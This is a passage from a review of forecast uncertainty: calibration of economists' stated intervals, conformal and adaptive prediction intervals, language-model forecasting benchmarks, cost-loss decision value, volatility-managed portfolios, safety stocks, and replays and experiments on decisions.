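The economists were much too confident about growth two years ahead. The 90% intervals based on their distributions contained the outcome only 61% of the time. They were too cautious one quarter ahead, and their 50% intervals for inflation contained the outcome 90% of the time.

Stated uncertainty falls as the forecast date gets closer, but not nearly fast enough. Annual growth is roughly a weighted sum of seven quarterly growth rates, so each new quarterly figure removes part of the uncertainty. If the quarterly rates are independent with variance $\sigma_q^2$, a forecast made $h$ quarters ahead (for $h$ up to 7) has the error variance

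$$\sigma_h^2=\sigma_q^2\sum_{j=0}^{h-1}w_j^2$$

The weights $w_0$ to $w_6$ are 1/4, 2/4, 3/4, 1, 3/4, 2/4 and 1/4, starting from the last quarter of the target year and working back. One quarter ahead, only the last quarter is still unknown, and the standard deviation should be 15% of its value two years ahead. Actual errors in growth forecasts shrank to 18%, but the forecasters' stated uncertainty shrank only to 46%. Clements suggests that forecasters may overlook how much of the year's growth the early quarters determine. They could have avoided the mistake by using the average past error at each lead time, which would give an interval of fixed width for that lead time.

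Stated uncertainty could still rise and fall with the errors at a given lead time, and the 2008 financial crisis gives one test of this. Clements finds that the errors of the average growth forecast two years ahead have a standard deviation of 1.21 points without the surveys from 2007 onwards and 1.60 with them. Average stated uncertainty at that lead time was 1.03 without those surveys and 1.01 with them, so the economists did not anticipate the turbulence.

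Marco Del Negro of the New York Fed tested the relationship more fully on the surveys from 1982 to 2022 in Liberty Street Economics' *Can Professional Forecasters Predict Uncertain Times?* (2024). He used the same logarithmic fit that Van Schaeybroeck and Vannitsem use for ensembles. A slope of 1 means errors grow in proportion to the stated standard deviation, and a slope of 0 means the two are unrelated.

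For growth, the slope between stated uncertainty and error size was close to zero more than five quarters ahead and statistically indistinguishable from 1 at three quarters or less. For inflation, it was between 0.2 and 0.5 at the longer lead times, so doubling the stated uncertainty went with errors only about 15% to 40% larger. It also approached 1 as the lead time shortened. The pattern was similar when Del Negro looked only at how each economist's uncertainty changed over time. Economists therefore widened their distributions once a turbulent period had begun, but not a year or more beforehand.

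A slope of 1 is compatible with Clements's finding that short-range uncertainty is too high, because doubling every stated standard deviation leaves the slope unchanged. But Del Negro (2024), in *Are Professional Forecasters Overconfident?*, disagrees with Clements about the average size of stated uncertainty, concluding that at horizons of less than a year it matches the errors on average. The coarse ranges in the survey may explain part of the difference. If an economist puts all the probability in one range, the standard deviation could be anything from zero to half the range's width, so the estimate depends on the shape the researcher assumes. Clements fits a triangle in such cases, while Del Negro uses a more flexible method from Bassetti, Casarin and Del Negro (2022), in *A Bayesian Approach for Inference on Probabilistic Surveys*.

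Users can't identify the more accurate economists by looking for narrower distributions either. Among the 23 economists who had taken part often enough, Clements found rank correlations between stated uncertainty and error size ranging from −0.51 to 0.37, depending on the variable, the lead time and the method. For inflation more than a year ahead, the more confident economists were, if anything, less accurate.

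It is hard to say whether the economists missed warning signs of turbulence or had none to see. The statistical model of Clark and colleagues also has little basis for widening its bands before a recession.

### Customers who are hard to forecast

*Evaluation Choices Decide the Forecasting Leaderboard* (Islam and Mohammed, 2026) compares 25 methods of predicting how much each of 1,887 customers will spend per month on Field Nation, a marketplace where companies hire technicians for on-site work. The forecasts start from eight different dates and extend up to six months ahead.

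They used conformal prediction to build an interval around each method's forecast for a customer, based only on that customer's past errors. Customers whose spending was harder to forecast in the past therefore get wider intervals. The coverage figures below come from 193,067 records, each for one method, customer and starting date.

| Type of customer | Spending | 80% intervals cover | 95% intervals cover |
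|---|---|---|---|
| Smooth | Frequent, similar amounts | 81.5% | 92.5% |
| Erratic | Frequent, varying amounts | 79.6% | 88.4% |
| Intermittent | Infrequent, similar amounts | 71.4% | 74.1% |
| Lumpy | Infrequent, varying amounts | 71.0% | 74.2% |

The 80% intervals cover 78.2% of outcomes overall, close to the target, but they are least reliable for the customers who are hardest to forecast. For intermittent and lumpy customers, about a quarter of outcomes fall outside the 95% intervals, which should miss only 5%.

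Moving from an 80% interval to a 95% one adds only about three percentage points of coverage for these customers. The misses are probably large orders or sudden stops unlike anything in the customers' short records. A 95% conformal interval needs at least 19 past errors, because the method picks its width from a ranked list of those errors, and with fewer than 19 the rank it needs is past the end of the list. Each customer has six-month forecasts from at most seven earlier starting dates, and forecasts from neighbouring dates overlap, so a few unusual months can affect many of the errors. A forecaster could pool the errors of customers with similar spending patterns, as the Mondrian method does, but the pooled width would be wrong for customers who differ from the rest of their group.

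Islam and Mohammed built similar intervals for monthly sales of individual products in Walmart stores, and these had the same problem. With one simple forecasting method, the 95% intervals covered 86% of outcomes for smooth products, 79% for intermittent ones and 68% for lumpy ones. The figures for the marketplace may overstate how well its system performs, because the system gives no forecast for customers with less than 13 months of history, roughly 3,600 of its 5,779.

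The method with the best point forecasts ranked eleventh on a version of the interval score. Across the 25 methods, the rank correlation between point accuracy and interval quality was 0.39 overall and 0.02 for intermittent customers. On the Walmart data it was 0.89, so the mismatch may depend on the company or the set of methods. Islam and Mohammed built every method's intervals in the same way, so these rankings don't show whether a method's own estimate of its uncertainty would have produced better intervals.

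### When a model's spread matches its errors

*Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* compares intervals of nearly constant width with intervals whose width follows the model's estimate of its uncertainty. Neural networks forecast one step ahead on six collections of time series. The researchers estimated uncertainty from percentiles the network predicted by quantile regression, from ensembles of separately trained networks, or from dropout, which runs one network many times with a random part switched off each time.

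A conformal correction then used a moving window of recent errors to scale each interval towards 90% coverage. The score was the interval score plus a penalty when coverage fell well below 90%, so lower is better.

On one solar power series, constant-width intervals scored 0.36, while intervals from quantile regression that adapted to the expected error scored 0.22 to 0.23. The table gives averages over all 22 solar series and 21 weekly series from the M4 forecasting competition, for one type of network. Each row compares constant width with width proportional to the spread, around the same point forecasts.

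| Data and source of spread | Score, constant width | Score, width follows spread | Coverage, constant | Coverage, follows spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Solar, quantile regression | 0.60 | 0.41 | 90% | 90% |
| Solar, ensemble | 0.58 | 0.51 | 90% | 91% |
| Solar, dropout | 0.58 | 0.66 | 90% | 89% |
| M4 weekly, quantile regression | 0.47 | 0.46 | 90% | 84% |
| M4 weekly, ensemble | 0.48 | 0.45 | 90% | 90% |
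| M4 weekly, dropout | 0.50 | 0.60 | 90% | 82% |

Quantile regression improved the solar intervals by about a third. The centres didn't change, so this gain came from the width. Letting the upper and lower ends move separately improved the score further, from 0.41 to 0.36, so width alone accounted for most of the total gain.

Dropout made the intervals worse on both collections. With another type of network, dropout's coverage on the weekly series fell from 90% to 75% and its score rose from 0.56 to 1.05. The dropout spread measures how sensitive the network is to losing some of its parts, which may have little to do with how noisy the series is. The conformal correction can't fix this because it multiplies every spread by the same number.

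On 20 monthly series of US economic data, making the interval width follow the spread improved the average score by up to 19% or worsened it by up to 38%, depending on the network and the source of the spread. These figures are uncertain because the scores varied widely between series. The researchers also discarded series that their networks forecast badly, so the comparison provides little evidence about cases where the point forecast fails.

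The solar result probably comes largely from the time of day. Solar panels produce nothing at night, so a constant-width interval is needlessly wide for hours at a time. A forecaster could capture some of the gain with a separate fixed width for each hour. The comparison doesn't include that method, so we can't tell from it how much better quantile regression is at distinguishing an uncertain afternoon from a predictable one.

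### Asking language models for a range

Language models can give intervals for questions where there are no past errors to set the width. The models in QuantSightBench were all overconfident, but newer models have done better on a different kind of question.

Vivalt (2026), in *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, gave six models the registered plans of economics experiments, such as tests of a pricing scheme, and asked how large the effects would be. The models gave an average forecast and percentiles. They had no internet access, and each was asked only about papers released after its training data ended. The full set has 1,459 questions from 36 papers, and the newest model, GPT-6 Astra, answered the 862 questions from the 21 most recent papers.

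For five of the models, the 80% intervals contained between 74.7% and 82.9% of the results. Given the number of papers, none of these differs significantly from 80%. The intervals from the sixth and oldest model, GPT-5.1, contained 65.3%. When Vivalt sorted the questions into five groups by interval width, the average error was generally larger in the groups with wider intervals.

A small trial gives a noisy result, so a forecast can miss that result even if it is right about the treatment's true effect. On the questions where Vivalt could estimate this sampling noise, it accounted for about 39% of GPT-6 Astra's average squared error. Researchers usually register how many participants they plan to recruit, so a model can use that number to predict part of its own error without any special information about the treatment.

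This is good evidence that the widths are informative, but Vivalt didn't test whether they work better than a constant width around the same forecasts, or than a simple rule such as a wider interval for a larger predicted effect. The result also doesn't show whether coverage is 80% within each width group. A few papers account for much of the total error, so the widths may mainly distinguish between papers and be less useful for identifying the harder questions within a paper.

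Vivalt also looked at how the intervals might change a decision. Someone picking the most promising 10% of treatments could rank them by average forecast or by the 90th percentile, which favours treatments that might work very well. Switching from the average to the 90th percentile would replace 21% to 40% of the picks, depending on the model. The analysis doesn't show that the new picks are better. A treatment's 90th percentile can be high simply because its trial is small and the reported result will be noisy, and a larger reported effect doesn't help a policymaker if it is only noise.

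Ning, Li and colleagues (2026) obtained much worse intervals from DeepSeek's V4 models in *Predictive Credit*. The models forecast how a planned change to a machine-learning system, such as stronger regularisation or more training rounds, would affect its performance on new data. They received a description of the experiment and, for some forecasts, a card explaining why the change should work.

On 144 experiments, the card widened the 80% intervals by 21% on average, but coverage was 51.4% without it and 49.3% with it. Coverage would have risen to about 60% if the errors were normal and every interval had become 21% wider around the same centre. Across the six versions of the information that Ning and colleagues tried, coverage ranged from 45.8% to 53.5%. Of the 144 cards, 78 were empty forms, so these results partly measure the effect of giving a model an empty form.

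The same thing happened in a separate set of 120 experiments, where the explanations were mostly complete or at least available. The average width of the intervals for changes in accuracy doubled, from 4.6 to 9.4 percentage points, but coverage rose only from 59.2% to 61.3%. Doubling the width of every interval would have raised coverage to about 90% if the errors were normal. Much of the extra width must have gone to cases that didn't need it, or to a few very wide intervals. The interval score got worse, from 19.3 to 23.1.

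Ning and colleagues also report that coverage was only 24% to 31% among experiments where performance changed substantially. This figure is harder to interpret because selecting experiments for their extreme outcomes lowers coverage even for a perfect forecaster.

The two studies used different models and questions and allowed different amounts of reasoning. Their forecasts also differed in accuracy, which bears directly on the widths. GPT-6 Astra's average squared error in Vivalt's study was about half that of always predicting no effect. On Ning and colleagues' 144 experiments, the forecasts made from the description were no more accurate than always predicting no change. A model that predicts results this poorly is unlikely to predict which of its forecasts will be furthest off. When the researchers wrote a note that revealed the true mechanism in a set of artificial tasks, the average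 error fell from 6.4 to 3.8 percentage points, so the models could use good information when given it.

### What successful widths depend on

Interval width follows error best when the error comes from something observable at the time of the forecast, such as a trial's sample size or the hour of the day for solar power. *Distribution-Aware Conformal Prediction* tested this idea on artificial data. In one test, the noise grew with the size of the signal, a pattern that quantile regression can learn from past data. The adaptive intervals from quantile regression scored about 0.60, against 0.67 to 0.73 for constant-width intervals.

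In another test, the series began to follow a pattern that hadn't appeared in training. Quantile regression couldn't detect the change, and none of its intervals reached the required coverage. Dropout did better, because removing parts of the network changed its forecasts more when the input was unfamiliar. Dropout spread made things worse on the solar data, but it can still be useful when the main danger is a new situation. A forecaster who doesn't know which kind of difficulty to expect can't choose the right source of spread in advance.

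Real changes are harder to handle, as shown by data on pedestrian counts whose test cases included the COVID-19 period. Constant-width intervals covered only about 80% to 84% of outcomes. For one network, widths based on an ensemble raised coverage to 90% and improved the score from 1.46 to 0.86. But scores on these data were among the worst of the six collections, and several other combinations of network and width method still fell short of the coverage target.

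When the cause of the difficulty isn't visible, a forecaster can still react to recent misses. Kim, Byun and colleagues (2026), in *Downside-Controlled Online Forecast Combination under Delayed and Revised Outcomes*, tested a method called adaptive conformal inference, which widens the interval after a miss and narrows it after a hit. In its usual form, the method updates the miss rate $\alpha_t$ that it uses to set the next interval:

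$$\alpha_{t+1}=\alpha_t+\gamma(\alpha-\text{miss}_t)$$

Here $\alpha$ is the target miss rate, $\text{miss}_t$ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and $\gamma$ controls the speed of adjustment. For 90% intervals, nine hits offset one miss.

Kim and colleagues compared the adaptive intervals with a single calibrated width around the same forecasts, a comparison missing from Vivalt's study. The adaptive intervals had a better interval score in 13 of 14 combinations of data set and forecasting model. They also did better in next-day electricity demand forecasts for all seven European zones. However, they were wider than the fixed intervals on the benchmark data sets, so part of their advantage there may come from correcting a fixed width that had become too narrow on average. Regularly recalculating the fixed width might close some of the gap.

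This approach needs frequent outcomes that arrive soon after the forecast. Electricity operators get a provisional demand figure quickly and a settled one months later. Kim and colleagues found that corrections to the point forecasts worked better when they were based on the settled figures, which the researchers also used to evaluate them. An economist who forecasts growth two years ahead has to wait two years to learn that an interval was too narrow, and the recession that caused the miss may be over by then.

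## Decisions replayed on past data

A replay applies a decision rule to each forecast in a past record and uses the recorded outcomes to add up what the decisions would have cost. To measure what a changing width is worth, a researcher can run the replay twice with the same point forecasts, once with the changing widths and once with a constant width calculated from earlier errors. The difference in total cost is the value of the changing width to a user who follows the rule.

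Replays can't show whether a grower would notice that tonight's interval is unusually wide, or act on it. They also assume that the decisions would not have changed the outcomes. This is safe for a road manager, since salting doesn't change the weather, but a large fund that sells shares whenever volatility rises may push prices down itself. Replays can also exaggerate a forecast's value, because someone who tries many decision rules on the same past data and reports only the best will find some value even in worthless forecasts.

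Short records are also noisy. The road manager from the decision theory section pays 1,000 to salt and loses 6,000 when an unsalted road freezes. When the forecast low is 2 degrees, knowing the width saves 258 a night on average. Even so, using the width would seem to lose money in about 9% of replays of 100 such nights, half of them difficult. The road should freeze on about 13 of the 50 difficult nights, but if it freezes on 8 or fewer, salting on all 50 costs more than it saves.

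### The cost-loss value curve

Weather researchers usually replay a yes-or-no decision like the road manager's. The user can pay $C$ to protect against an event that would otherwise cost $L$, and the event happens on a share $o$ of occasions. Without a forecast, the user either always protects, at a cost of $C$, or never does, at an average cost of $oL$, whichever is cheaper. With perfect forecasts, the user protects only when the event is coming, at an average cost of $oC$. The value of a real forecast is the share of this possible saving that it delivers:

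$$V=\frac{\min(C,\,oL)-E}{\min(C,\,oL)-oC}$$

Here $E$ is the average cost of acting on the forecast. $V$ is 1 for a perfect forecast and 0 for one that is no better than always or never protecting, and it can be negative for a misleading forecast. $V$ depends on $C$ and $L$ only through their ratio $r=C/L$, so a single curve of $V$ against $r$ covers every user of this kind.

Richardson, in *Predictability and economic value*, gives the curve for a forecast that says only yes or no:

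$$V=\frac{\min(r,o)-F(1-o)r+Ho(1-r)-o}{\min(r,o)-or}$$

$H$ is the share of events that the forecast predicted, and $F$ is the share of non-events for which it gave a false alarm. When $r=o$, the formula reduces to $H-F$, which is the highest point of the curve. Users with a higher or lower $r$ gain less, and many gain nothing.

Zhu, Toth and colleagues (2001), in *On the Economic Value of Ensemble Based Weather Forecasts*, show how a forecast can be worthless to some users. In their example, two farmers live where frost comes on 20% of nights. Protecting a crop costs one farmer 90% of the possible loss and the other 5%. Suppose frost follows 80% of the "frost" forecasts and 10% of the "no frost" forecasts. The first farmer never has reason to protect the crop, because the chance of frost never reaches 90%, and the second always does, because it never falls below 5%. The forecast therefore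 changes neither farmer's decision.

Richardson found the same thing in forecasts from the European weather centre, ECMWF, of more than 1 mm of rain in a day, issued five days ahead in the winter of 2001–02. A single forecast delivered up to 40% of the possible saving for users with a ratio near 0.3, and nothing for users below 0.2 or above 0.6. The few estimates of real users' ratios that Richardson cites are all low: 0.03 for drying raisins, 0.02 to 0.05 for orchards, 0.01 to 0.12 for loading fuel onto aircraft and 0.125 for gritting roads. (The useful range moves with the frequency of the event, so such users could still gain from single forecasts of something rarer.)

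An ensemble gives the probability of an event as the share of runs that predict it, corrected for past bias. A user then protects whenever the probability is above $r$, so each user can set a different threshold. Every user in Richardson's comparison gained more from the ensemble than from the single forecast.

Zhu and colleagues used US forecasts of large-scale weather from April to June 1999 to compare a 14-run ensemble with a single run of a more detailed model that took about as much computing power. One day ahead, the ensemble was worth more to most users, except those with cost-loss ratios between about 0.2 and 0.5. Five days ahead, virtually everyone did better with the ensemble. The ensemble did badly at very low ratios, because the smallest nonzero probability it can give with 14 runs is 1 in 14. Richardson calculates that users with low ratios could benefit from ensembles of several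 hundred runs when the event is rare.

The same pattern appears in AI forecasting. In *Uncertainty-Aware End-to-End AI Weather Forecasting*, an AI ensemble's one-day forecasts of unusually warm weather had value at cost-loss ratios from 0.01 to 0.71, while a single AI forecast had value from 0.06 to 0.56. For unusually strong winds, neither had any value from day 7 onwards.

Some of these values are too high for a real user to reach. *MW-Nowcast* (2026), which describes a system for forecasting extreme rain up to six hours ahead, tries every attainable probability threshold for each ratio and reports the highest value on the test data. One of those thresholds is zero, which means always protecting, so a user with a low ratio can never appear to lose by using the forecast. Real users have to choose a threshold from past performance, and according to a guide from CAWCR, an Australian weather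 research partnership, they may get less value if conditions change or the past sample is small. Zhu and colleagues corrected their ensemble's probabilities with data from February 1999, outside the test period. They corrected the single forecast on the test period itself, which if anything favoured the single forecast.

### How much the changing spread adds

The value curve compares an ensemble with a forecast that has no probabilities, so it doesn't isolate the benefit of a changing width. Toth notes in *Ensemble forecasting* that a forecaster can also get probabilities from a single forecast and the record of its errors. Intervals made this way have a constant width.

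The road example roughly shows how the gain divides. Suppose forecast lows are spread evenly between −10 and 10 degrees, and calm and difficult nights are equally common, with error standard deviations of 1 and 3 degrees. One manager salts whenever the forecast is below freezing. A second knows only the overall record of errors and salts below the best constant cutoff, which is 1.68 degrees when salting costs a sixth of the loss. A third knows each night's width and, at the same ratio, uses a cutoff of 0.97 degrees on calm nights and 2.90 on difficult ones. The table gives the value of each forecast for three cost-loss ratios.

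| Cost-loss ratio | Yes or no only | Probabilities from a constant width | Probabilities from the right width |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/2 | 84% | 84% | 84% |
| 1/6 | 52% | 66% | 70% |
| 1/20 | below zero | 47% | 59% |

At a ratio of 1/6, replacing yes-or-no forecasts with forecasts of the right width adds 18 percentage points of value, but a constant width alone adds 14. If the standard deviations were 1.8 and 2.2 instead, the value would be 69.9% with a constant width and 70.0% with a changing one. A replay that compared the ensemble only with a yes-or-no forecast would show a large gain in both cases.

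Zhu and colleagues recognise this and suggest two reasons why an ensemble might also beat a single forecast that has been given probabilities. Averaging many runs may put the centre of the forecast closer to the truth, and the spread may distinguish predictable days from unpredictable ones. They consider the second reason more important but did not test it by holding the centre fixed.

NCEP's *Economic Value of Weather Forecasts*, a training page from the US forecasting centre that ran the ensemble, argues for the same view from a mistaken premise. It considers a user whose cost-loss ratio equals the chance that a "yes" from the single forecast is right. According to the page, adding probabilities to the single forecast can't help this user, so the ensemble's advantage must come from daily changes in reliability. In fact, the probabilities would help. Forecast lows of −5 degrees and −0.1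 degrees both count as "yes" for frost, but frost is much more likely with the first, even if the error distribution never changes.

Atger (1999), in *The skill of ensemble prediction systems*, separated the effects of the ensemble's mean and spread by comparing the ECMWF ensemble with a forecast that kept its mean but took the error distribution from past errors. Most of the ensemble's skill over Europe came from its mean. The raw spread made the forecasts slightly worse, and it helped only after Atger calibrated its size. Atger scored the probabilities rather than measuring costs, but Richardson explains that this kind of score equals the total value to a group of users whose ratios are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Real users' ratios seem to cluster at the low end, where the width matters more in the example above, so Atger's result may understate the width's value to them.

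The closest thing to a full replay is in von Hardenberg's *End to end ensemble forecasting* (2001), which covers decisions about quantities rather than yes-or-no choices. The decisions were how much electricity to produce for 12 cities around the world and how much wind power to expect at a British site, from January 1999 to October 2000. In both cases, ECMWF's ensemble led to better decisions than ECMWF's best single run with its historical errors added around it, which is in effect a constant-width forecast.

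On about two-thirds of the days, the two forecasts were statistically indistinguishable. On the others, the ensemble did better on average. This fits the earlier finding that most days have ordinary spread and only unusual days offer a gain. But the ensemble's centre differed from the single run's, so some of the benefit may come from a better centre. The study estimates that using at least about 100 runs, instead of 51, would make the two forecasts distinguishable on over 95% of days. That would not necessarily make the forecasts more useful, because a larger ensemble can also reveal differences too small to matter.

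For temperatures at a single site, the gain is probably small. The calibrated standard deviations in *Probabilistic temperature forecasting* varied by only 5% to 20% of their average. A variation of 10% matches the example above with standard deviations of 1.8 and 2.2, where the road manager gains almost nothing.

### Investing less when prices are volatile

Volatility, the standard deviation of returns, is much easier to predict than returns, because large price swings tend to follow large price swings. The trader's rule from the decision theory section sets the best holding at $\mu/(\gamma\sigma^2)$, so an investor who expects a constant return $\mu$ should hold much less when $\sigma$ is high.

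Fleming, Kirby and Ostdiek (2001), in *The Economic Value of Volatility Timing*, replayed portfolio decisions based on volatility forecasts, using daily returns from US stock, bond and gold futures. They kept the expected returns constant, so the holdings changed only when the predicted volatilities and correlations did. These portfolios did better than fixed ones with the same target return and volatility, even after trading costs. In a 2003 follow-up, they estimated volatility from price movements within each day instead of from daily returns. They calculated that a risk-averse investor would pay 0.5 to 2 percentage points of return a year for the better estimates.

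Moreira and Muir (2017), in *Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, used a simpler rule on monthly US data that go back to 1926 for the stock market as a whole. Each month's holding is

$$\frac{c}{\text{variance of last month's daily returns}}$$

where $c$ is a constant that gives the strategy the same overall volatility as simply holding the market. The strategy earned 4.9% a year more than its exposure to the market would explain, an excess that investors call alpha. Combining it with an ordinary holding of the market raised the Sharpe ratio, which is the average return above cash divided by its standard deviation, by about 25%. The rule also worked for several other strategies, such as buying recent winners.

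To get that 25%, however, an investor has to combine the two portfolios in the best proportions, which depend on returns over the whole period. Cederburg, O'Doherty and colleagues tested the rule on 103 share strategies in *On the Performance of Volatility-Managed Portfolios* (2020). The managed versions tended to have positive alphas, but in direct comparisons they beat the originals only about half the time. When the researchers chose the proportions using only data available at the time, the combinations generally had lower Sharpe ratios than the original strategies, mainly because the best proportions kept changing and were hard to predict from past data.

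Two later papers narrow the disagreement. Barroso and Detzel (2021), in *Do Limits to Arbitrage Explain the Benefits of Volatility-Managed Portfolios?*, found that trading costs eliminate the alphas for most strategies but not for the market as a whole. DeMiguel, Martín-Utrera and Uppal (2024), in *A Multifactor Perspective on Volatility-Managed Portfolios*, found that a portfolio of several strategies did better when each strategy's weight varied with market volatility than when the weights were constant, even on new data and after trading costs.

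The volatility forecasts are largely undisputed, but the rule's success depends on whether expected returns rise with volatility. Suppose the standard deviation of returns is 1 on calm days and 3 on turbulent ones, the two are equally common, and average returns are small by comparison. If the expected return is the same on both kinds of day, a holding proportional to $1/\sigma^2$ has a Sharpe ratio 67% higher than a constant holding. If the expected return is three times as high on turbulent days, the Sharpe ratios are equal. If it is nine times as high, the changing holding's Sharpe ratio is 40% lower. An investor who has the right interval width every month can therefore still do worse than with a constant holding, because the expected return at the centre of the interval may change with the width and is much harder to estimate.

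### Safety stocks

Stock control avoids this difficulty, because the newsvendor rule turns the predicted spread directly into a buffer above the sales forecast. Trapero, Cardós and Kourentzes (2019), in *Empirical Safety Stock Estimation Based on Kernel and GARCH Models*, compared ways of setting that buffer on simulated demand and on sales data from a manufacturer. The textbook method assumes normal errors with a constant variance. A kernel estimate keeps the distribution constant but takes its shape from past errors. A GARCH model lets the variance change:

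$$\sigma_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,e_t^2+b\,\sigma_t^2$$

Here $e_t$ is the latest error, and $\omega$, $a$ and $b$ are constants that the model fits to past errors. The buffer grows after a large error and then shrinks back gradually.

The best method depended on the lead time, which is how long the company waits for a delivery. The kernel estimate was the most suitable for short lead times, so getting the shape of the distribution right mattered more there than letting the width vary. GARCH was better for long lead times. The comparison covered how often the company avoided running out of stock, how much money it tied up in stock, and how many orders it filled late.

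Trapero and colleagues point out that forecast errors can come in calm and turbulent spells even when demand doesn't. Two forecasts of the next eight weeks' sales, made a week apart, share seven of those weeks, so their errors will usually be similar. A replay should use only the errors a company would know when placing an order, which come from eight-week periods that have already finished and so don't overlap the one it is ordering for. The error of the forecast made a week earlier depends on sales that haven't happened yet.

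### Sharing out scarce supplies

During an epidemic, a health agency may have to divide a fixed supply of a resource such as ventilators among regions before it knows how many patients each will have. In *Evaluating Infectious Disease Forecasts with Allocation Scoring Rules*, Gerding, Reich and colleagues (2023) use each forecaster's probabilities to find the division that should leave the fewest patients without what they need. They score the forecaster by how many patients would have gone without with that division.

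The best division makes $F_i(x_i)$ equal in every region, where $x_i$ is the amount that region $i$ receives and $F_i(x)$ is the forecast probability that the region needs no more than $x$. If one region were more likely to run out than another, the agency could reduce the expected shortage by moving a unit to it from the other.

Suppose two regions each expect 100 patients, with normally distributed forecast errors that have standard deviations of 10 and 30, and every patient needs one unit. If the agency has 240 units, it should send 110 to the first region and 130 to the second. On average, 3.3 patients then go without, compared with 4.6 if it sends 120 to each. If it has exactly 200 units, it should send 100 to each, and the width of the forecast intervals doesn't matter. If it has only 160, it should send 90 to the first region and 70 to the second, because units sent to the more uncertain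 region are more likely to go unused. This saves the same 1.3 patients over an equal split, but more than 40 go without either way.

Gerding and colleagues applied the method to forecasts of COVID-19 hospital admissions in the United States. Its ranking of the forecasters often differed substantially from their ranking on the weighted interval score, which combines interval scores at several levels of probability. A forecaster with a good average score is therefore not always the best one for dividing supplies. The forecasters' intervals differed in their centres as well as their widths, so we can't tell from the rankings how much of the difference comes from the widths.

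### Calling a turn in inflation

A wider interval can also leave a user unable to say anything useful. Kuang (2026), in *Predictive Uncertainty with Revised Economic Data*, replayed calls on whether US inflation was slowing down. The outcome was the change from one three-month inflation rate to the next, measured in the official data after a later annual revision. The rule was to call inflation slowing if the 90% interval lay entirely below zero, to call it speeding up if the interval lay entirely above zero, and otherwise to make no call.

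The error in such a forecast has two parts, the error in predicting the first published figure and the later revision to that figure. Kuang computes two sets of intervals from the same point forecasts, assuming that the two parts are independent for the narrower set and allowing for any relationship between them for the wider set. The results below are for headline consumer prices in 46 months from 2022 to 2025.

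| Intervals | Average width | Outcomes inside | Correct calls | Wrong calls | No call |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Narrower | 3.3 points | 43 | 20 | 3 | 23 |
| Wider | 5.4 points | 44 | 8 | 0 | 38 |

The wider intervals avoided three wrong calls and gave up twelve correct ones. They help only a user who loses more than four times as much from a wrong call as from missing a correct one. Across the four inflation measures that Kuang tested, the wider intervals gave up 37 correct calls to avoid five wrong ones. For core consumer prices, which leave out food and energy, they avoided no wrong calls because the narrower intervals hadn't produced any.

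In June 2025, for example, the wider interval avoided a wrong call. Core inflation in consumer spending was forecast to slow by 1.56 points. The narrower interval, from −2.64 to −0.41, was entirely below zero and so indicated a slowdown. The wider one, from −3.27 to 0.34, included zero and so gave no call. Revised data showed inflation speeding up by 0.12 points.

The extra width guards against an unknown relationship between the two parts of the error. It is added every month and does not target the difficult ones. When Kuang widened the narrower intervals to match the wider ones without moving their centres, the results were almost the same as for the wider intervals, so the gain in coverage came from width alone. For headline consumer prices, the wider intervals had a better interval score than the narrower ones in 2022 and a worse one in each of the next three years. Intervals that were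 wide in 2022 and narrow afterwards would have scored better than both.

Kuang also tried something close to that, halving the weight of a forecast error for each year of its age. For headline prices, the narrower type of interval averaged 3.9 points wide in 2022, 4.2 in 2023, 3.6 in 2024 and 3.1 in 2025, so it was widest the year after 2022, the hardest year to forecast. Compared with equal weights, its interval score improved from 7.58 to 7.25 in 2022 but worsened from 3.37 to 4.16 in 2023. Over the whole period, the score worsened from 4.42 to 4.59, and the calls went from 20 correct and 3 wrong to 18 correct and 2 wrong.

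With another of Kuang's methods, which predicts the revision from the first published figure, the recent weighting improved the score slightly, from 4.13 to 4.03. Four years of overlapping monthly figures are too little data to show which result is typical. But the delay is to be expected when the width relies on past errors and difficult periods are short.

### Simulated companies

Historical data show only the outcome of the decision that someone actually made, whereas a simulator can test several decisions under identical conditions. In *RehearsalBench*, Siddiqui and Perera (2026) built a simulator of bank call centres from historical call records and asked ten AI language models to manage 14 fictional banks. Each model read management reports and chose a plan, such as moving staff to the evening or installing an AI voice agent. The simulator then ran every plan on the same sequences of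 calls, so differences in cost came from the plans and not from luck.

After the plan was final, each model predicted the effects of a fixed list of changes in a separate conversation and gave 80% intervals. Siddiqui and Perera scored the plans by how much they saved compared with changing nothing, and the forecasts by how much their interval scores improved on always predicting no effect.

| Model | Saving from its plans | Improvement in forecasts |
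|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 6.8% | 77% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 5.3% | 62% |
| Qwen3.8 Flash | 5.3% | 55% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 0.7% | 59% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.0% | 53% |

The leading forecasters' intervals contained 80% to 100% of the simulated effects, so they were slightly too wide if anything. Those of Claude Haiku 5.5 and Gemini 3.8 Flash often contained only 11% to 50%. Haiku's plans still saved 5% to 7%, like those of most other models. Gemini's saved nothing, mainly because it left operations unchanged in 75% of its runs. GPT-6 Luna forecast about as well as Haiku, but its plans cost more than doing nothing in 43% of its runs. The quality of a model's forecasts and intervals therefore did not reliably indicate the quality of its plans.

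These results can't show how much the interval widths helped decisions, because the models gave the scored intervals after choosing their plans. The forecast score also depends on both the width of an interval and the accuracy of its centre. All the models overstated some effects. For example, they predicted that a voice agent would increase repeat calls about five times as much as it did, and a constant width could not have corrected that error either.

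The same uncertainty affects a further test, in which 12 models forecast 33 real organisational changes, such as software teams adopting AI coding assistants. The models ranked in nearly the same order as in the simulator (rank correlation 0.92), and their coverage in the two settings was also strongly correlated (0.78). Siddiqui and Perera say they can't tell how much of the agreement comes from accurate estimates of the effects and how much from well-judged interval widths. One way to find out would be to keep each model's point forecasts, replace its intervals with ones of constant width, and have the same decision rule choose a plan from each version.

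## Experiments that give people an interval or only a single number

A replay applies the best rule every time, but a real road manager may not know the rule or may not trust the forecast enough to follow it. Experimenters can check what people do by giving them the same decisions with different forecasts. Usually one group gets only a point forecast, and another gets the same number with a range or a probability.

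### Salting roads for money

Roulston, Bolton and colleagues (2006), in *A Laboratory Study of the Benefits of Including Uncertainty Information*, turned the road manager's problem into a game. The 51 players were students at Pennsylvania State University, and fewer than 4% of them studied meteorology. Each ran a road company for three 30-night months. Salting cost 1,000 tokens a night. Leaving the road unsalted on a freezing night cost from 2,000 tokens on a Saturday to 10,000 on a Wednesday, so the chance of frost that justified salting ranged from 50% to 10%. Players received a dollar for every 1,000 tokens they had left at the end of one randomly chosen month.

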